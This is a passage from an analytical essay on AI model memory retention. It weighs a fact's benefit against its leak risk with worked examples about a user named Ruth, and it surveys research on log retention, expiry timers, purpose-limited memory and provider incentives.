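The rule compares remembering with asking again because Ruth can usually repeat a fact that her assistant has forgotten. Remembering that she likes aisle seats may improve every booking, but if the assistant can ask "aisle or window?", remembering saves her only the question. *Learning What to Remember* (2026), which treats retention as an optimisation problem, also includes the difficulty of getting a fact again. That difficulty is greater when Ruth is asleep and her assistant is ordering medicine, and greater still when nobody thinks to ask. The 50 for her allergy could represent a one-in-a-hundred chance that the note prevents a reaction she would rate at 5,000.

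Ruth also has to subtract any harm the note does from the gain, b. If a note is out of date, or keeps appearing in answers about other things, b can be negative, and then she shouldn't keep the note, however secure the storage is.

The loss L depends on what else is in the store. In the invented lithium example, each note raises the probability that the user takes the drug, from 0.2% to 2%, then 17% and finally 67%. If exposing the diagnosis would cause a loss of 5,000 units, the first note adds about 90 units to the expected loss, the second about 740 and the third 2,500. At a 1% yearly risk of exposure, a note that benefits the user by 10 units a year is worth storing if it is the first or second of these, but not if it is the third.

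For the same reason, deleting the obvious item may achieve little. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives an example in which two messages that revealed a user's location were deleted, but the location could still be inferred from two later messages.

As a fact gets older, p usually falls, because trips end and people move house. If p starts at p₀ and halves every h years, the rule gives a date for deletion:

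T = h × log₂(p₀b ÷ rL).

Suppose Ruth asked about sleep or side effects once a month during her treatment. The note about her depression was then worth 12 × 40 = 480 a year, far more than its cost of 50. If her need for it halved every year after the treatment ended, the provider should have deleted it after about 3.3 years. The note about her allergy doesn't lose value this way, since she is likely to need antibiotics at least as often at 70 as at 40.

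### Which answers are fragile

Dividing p × b by L gives the highest yearly risk at which a fact is still worth keeping. For the seat preference this is 600%, so the preference is worth keeping however high the risk is. For the allergy it is 12.5%, and for the depression it is 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

Keeping the note about the allergy would therefore still be the right decision if the risk were twelve times higher than assumed. The decision is more sensitive to b. Someone who mentions her allergy whenever she asks about medicine gains little from the note, and if b is below 4, she is better off without it.

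To justify leaving the depression note with the provider, Ruth would have to need it 25 times as often or lose only a twenty-fifth as much if it leaked. Either is plausible, since someone in treatment may need the note every month, and someone who talks openly about having been depressed may have little to lose.

The case for holding the note herself is much weaker than it looks in the table, because it fails if the risk r is 0.04% instead of 0.02%. Nobody can estimate such a small risk that precisely, and it would be far higher if she had a partner who knew her PIN.

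Because these numbers are so uncertain, an assistant has some reason to delay deleting memories. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) presents a proof that an agent unsure of a memory's value should keep it, because it can delete the memory later but can't recover a deleted one. The longer the memory might stay useful, the stronger the evidence for deleting it has to be. But the theorem covers only usefulness, not the risk of a leak, which can't be reversed either. Ruth can also repeat many of the facts that her assistant deletes. The argument for waiting is strongest for something she couldn't supply again, such as the name of a drug that made her ill twenty years ago, and weaker for the fact that she was depressed, which she won't forget.

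The same paper found that giving each memory a single score, as any rule of this kind does, reduced performance because the value of a memory varies with the question. Ruth's allergy matters a great deal when she asks about antibiotics but not at all when she books a flight, so p should count only the occasions when the fact matters.

### How quickly old data loses its value

Some of the best evidence comes from search engines that changed how long they kept their logs. Under pressure from European data protection officials, Yahoo cut the period from 13 months to 3 in December 2008. Microsoft's Bing cut it from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) used these changes to test whether the older data had been improving search results. It measured how much traffic British users sent from each engine to search sites, with the other engines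 as a comparison, because more people should leave the results to search again if the results get worse.

They found no detectable change in repeat searches. A typical search site received 0.85% of the clicks leaving an engine. After Bing's cut, that share fell by 0.05 percentage points over a two-month comparison. A fall would mean fewer repeat searches, but this one is small enough to be chance. The estimate for Yahoo is less precise and doesn't rule out a rise of about 0.2 percentage points.

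The companies mostly removed identifying details, such as internet addresses, and did not necessarily erase the searches. Old search logs are also easier to do without than old notes about one person. Search engines learn from everybody's queries, so new ones from other people can replace Ruth's old ones, but an assistant can't learn from other people's data that she is allergic to penicillin.

Personalised search is a closer comparison. Bennett, White and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling the Impact of Short- and Long-Term Behavior on Search Personalization*, used Bing logs to re-rank results for about 155,000 people. Up to six weeks of earlier history helped most with the first query of a session, when the session had no previous queries to use. By the fifth query, the current session accounted for half of the improvement. Using both worked best, but even then personalisation changed the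 measured quality of the results for only 9% of queries. Giving recent queries more weight than older ones made no detectable difference, so history seems to lose little of its usefulness within six weeks, though the study can't show what happens over years. Bennett and colleagues also cite earlier work in which recent history mattered most for new queries and older history for recurring ones.

More recent studies disagree about whether a longer history helps. In *MoF* (2026), a method for personalising language models did best on one task with about the last 128 interactions. But in *Personalizing Incremental Video Search with Hybrid Text and ID Embeddings* (2026), the improvement in ranking was 2.1% for people with the shortest viewing histories and 4.4% for those with the longest. These were different people, though, and the ordinary ranking served those with long histories worse, which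 left more room for improvement.

How fast data ages also depends on the subject. *Time Dependency, Data Flow* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2022) found that text from different Reddit forums lost its relevance at different rates. A single retention period would therefore suit some facts badly.

Experiments with agents suggest that limiting a memory's size can be harmless, but that age alone is a poor guide to what to delete. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) tested agents on chores in a simulated household. Agents with a memory completed 47 to 49 of 50 new tasks, compared with 39 for agents without one, and capping the memory's size did not reduce their performance. When three quarters of the entries were useless distractors, deleting the oldest entries cut the relevant share of what the agent retrieved from 16% to 4%. The share stayed at about 17%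 when the software also considered other factors, such as whether an entry had helped before.

Useful notes can also go unused for a long time. In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), the entries that helped agents working on software had a median age of 19 to 53 tasks, depending on the memory system. Use is also uneven, and *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the most-used tenth of memories accounted for 21% to 62% of all uses. Deleting the rest would make the store much smaller, but it would also remove the note about Ruth's allergy.

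### A record of a whole life

OpenAI's Sam Altman hopes that an assistant will eventually remember everything. In May 2025 he described the ideal as a "very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context" that would hold every conversation, book and email of a person's life, according to BusinessGhana's *Sam Altman's goal for ChatGPT to remember your whole life*. He later told Big Technology that even the world's best human assistant can't remember every word their employer has ever said, but that AI will. Gordon Bell and Jim Gemmell's 2009 book *Total Recall*, reviewed by the information scholar Blanchette, was on the same theme.

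The best argument for such a record is that nobody knows in advance what will matter. *Learning What to Remember* points out that a memory irrelevant today may become essential later, as Ruth's scattered remarks about sleep could.

Even so, if she stored all three facts with the provider, she would gain 33 units a year and lose 52, so she would be better off with no memory. A complete record would be worse, because it contains far more combinations of facts that reveal something.

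A record that is too risky to leave with the provider may be worth keeping if the user holds it herself. Suppose it contains 10,000 remarks, each with a 1% chance per year of bringing her one unit of benefit, and that exposure of the whole record would do her 50,000 units of harm. Her expected benefit is 100 units a year. Her expected harm is 500 units a year if the provider holds the record and the risk of exposure is 1%, but only 10 if she holds it and the risk is 0.02%. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, since even a trillion tokens of plain text take up about 4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

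It is less clear whether a model could use all of a lifelong record. In *LUCid* (2026), the mid-sized model Qwen-3.5-27B answered 74% of questions correctly when it received only the relevant part of a user's history. With 200 sessions in its context, it answered 47.5% correctly, barely more than the 46% it got right with no history. A lifelong record would be more useful than a short one only with a good search program or a much better model.

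### Nothing kept by default

Of the commercial assistants that Jarin and colleagues list, only the French company Mistral's starts with memory off.

*What should AI forget?* argues for a more cautious default, on the grounds that a fact's usefulness in one conversation does not by itself justify keeping it afterwards. The researchers asked 146 American adults about things they had told an AI and later wanted it to forget. The 179 incidents went well beyond the usual lists of sensitive data, and included low opinions of oneself and a job search that an employer didn't know about. Some people had said too much when they were upset, short of sleep or drunk. They could not be expected to open a temporary chat first, which is a good argument for a default that doesn't require users to act.

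For Ruth, an empty memory scores zero on both sides, which beats storing everything with the provider. But keeping just the seat and the allergy would leave her 29 units a year better off. Goel and colleagues similarly object that a system which stores nothing meets every privacy requirement but helps nobody.

*What should AI forget?* proposes selective forgetting. In its prototype, users choose which of 15 categories to protect, and all are selected at the start. A conversation that touches on a protected category never enters the memory, and by default it disappears after 24 hours. Fifteen people who tried the prototype found it easier to understand and more trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards, though a one-hour session can't show what they would miss months later. Health is one of the categories, so the prototype would discard Ruth's allergy unless she changed the setting or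 made an exception. Because it excludes whole conversations from memory, it would also lose a seat preference she mentioned while talking about her depression.

### Memory limited to a purpose

Under one policy, an assistant may keep a fact but use it only for the kind of task the user gave it for. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that does this for spending limits. It applies "only sixty tonight" just to that night's order, but saves a usual limit of forty dollars in the user's profile with a period of validity. Similarly, GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, uses facts about a software project only in that project.

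Limits on what notes may be used for can raise b, by keeping notes out of answers where they do harm, and lower the part of r that comes from the assistant's own messages. They don't protect against a thief who copies the whole store. If half of Ruth's risk came from misdirected messages and these limits removed all of it, the risk of storing her three facts with the provider would fall from 52 units a year to 26, below the unchanged gain of 33. Storing all three would then be slightly better than storing none, but she would still do far better by leaving out the depression.

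The limits can also hide a fact when the assistant needs it. Goel and colleagues found that restricting what an assistant may recall reduced inappropriate disclosures but made it less helpful. In *Delivered, Not Used*, 13 of the 138 useful entries traced in one memory system came from a different software project, and a strict limit would have blocked them. If Ruth's allergy is filed under health, her agent must still be able to find it when shopping for her at a pharmacy.

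### Expiry unless renewed

The legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger proposed expiry dates for personal data in *Delete*, also published in 2009. Software would ask for a date whenever someone stored something, and delete it on that date unless the person had changed the date, he explains in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Should Information Have an Expiration Date?* He also wanted a law to make forgetting the default, according to Schneier on Security's *Teaching Computers How to Forget*. He told Big Think that without forgetting, people lose the ability to forgive and to accept that others change. An assistant that never forgets could keep treating Ruth as a depressed person long after she has recovered, which would harm her even if nobody else ever saw the note.

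Current systems usually renew a fact automatically when it is used. GitHub's Copilot deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a 180-day limit for an assistant's long-term memory and advises against storing anything the software has inferred there.

Whether these timers delete a fact depends on p but not on b. If Ruth's needs arise at random, the chance that a fact goes unused for t years is e^(−pt). Over 180 days, that chance is 5% for her seat preference and 78% for her allergy, so the software would probably delete the allergy first, even though it is the more valuable fact. Over 28 days, the chances are 63% and 96%. A short timer suits Copilot better, because it can usually find a deleted fact again by reading the code.

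Formulas modelled on human forgetting can be harsher still. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) scores each memory as

R = e^(−t/S),

where t is the number of days since its last use and S starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each use. The software deletes the memory when R falls below a threshold. If that threshold were 0.01, an allergy mentioned once would last less than five days. To survive two years of disuse, it would need about 158 earlier uses. The researchers did not simulate the passage of time, so their results can't show what such a formula loses.

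A better timer would account for what happens if the fact is missing. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) comes close. When its memory is full, the software clears out stale entries, merges duplicates and drops the least important items. If that isn't enough, it removes sensitive items of little use. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests of this approach, forgetting preserved coherence and privacy without making the agent less capable. But a full memory is the wrong trigger for forgetting Ruth's depression, because remembering it does more harm than good however much space is left.

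Asking before deleting would solve most of the problem with allergies. Checking every five years whether Ruth was still allergic to penicillin would reduce her benefit by 0.2 units a year and protect a net gain of 23. If she ignores the question, the assistant should risk whichever mistake is less harmful, so it should keep an unconfirmed allergy, with its date attached, but delete an unconfirmed note about her depression.

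### When the gain and the loss fall on different people

So far L has counted only Ruth's own loss. When her assistant remembers Tom's coeliac disease, much of the benefit is hers, but Tom is the one harmed if the note leaks. L should therefore include his loss too, though Ruth may not know how large it is, and the sum still leaves out whether Tom would have agreed. The problem is greatest for a lifelong record, because it includes what other people said in every conversation Ruth has had.

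Children raise a similar difficulty, because a parent may get the convenience of a record that the child has to live with. Children also have more years ahead in which a record could leak. At a 1% risk each year, a note about a ten-year-old has an even chance of leaking by the time the child is 80. Most of what an assistant could learn about a ten-year-old will be out of date within a year or two, so short expiry periods would lose little useful information, with exceptions for things like allergies.

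A default set for the typical user can also badly hurt a minority. Suppose remembering a certain fact gives everyone 2 units of benefit a year, with a 1% chance each year that the fact is exposed. For 95 people in 100, exposure would do 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 1 unit a year and most of them should keep the fact. For the other five, who might have an abusive partner or a job that depends on a medical certificate, exposure would do 20,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 200 units a year. Multiplying r by L also treats a small chance of ruin as equal to frequent small annoyances with the same expected harm, but many people would give up more than that amount to avoid ruin.

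The provider does a different sum altogether. It gains from memory when a user finds it hard to leave, which is why Big Technology calls ChatGPT's memory a potential moat, and it pays only part of the loss from a leak. If it bears a share s of that loss and gains g a year from the fact, it profits from keeping the fact whenever

g > s × r × L.

When s is 5%, the provider loses 2.5 units a year by keeping the note about Ruth's depression, while Ruth loses 50. A gain of 3 units is therefore enough to give the provider a reason to keep it.

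Competition can also lead companies to keep data for longer. In April 2011 Yahoo went back to keeping its logs for 18 months, saying it had to keep up with rivals and needed more data to personalise its services. Chiou and Tucker found no measurable effect on repeat searches this time either, though their measure might have missed improvements in personalised news or shopping.

Larger penalties would raise s and so bring the provider's decision closer to Ruth's. Vastaamo's fine came to about €18 per person in its database, less than a tenth of what the extortionist demanded from each patient. The bankruptcy cost the company's owners far more than the fine but compensated none of the patients.
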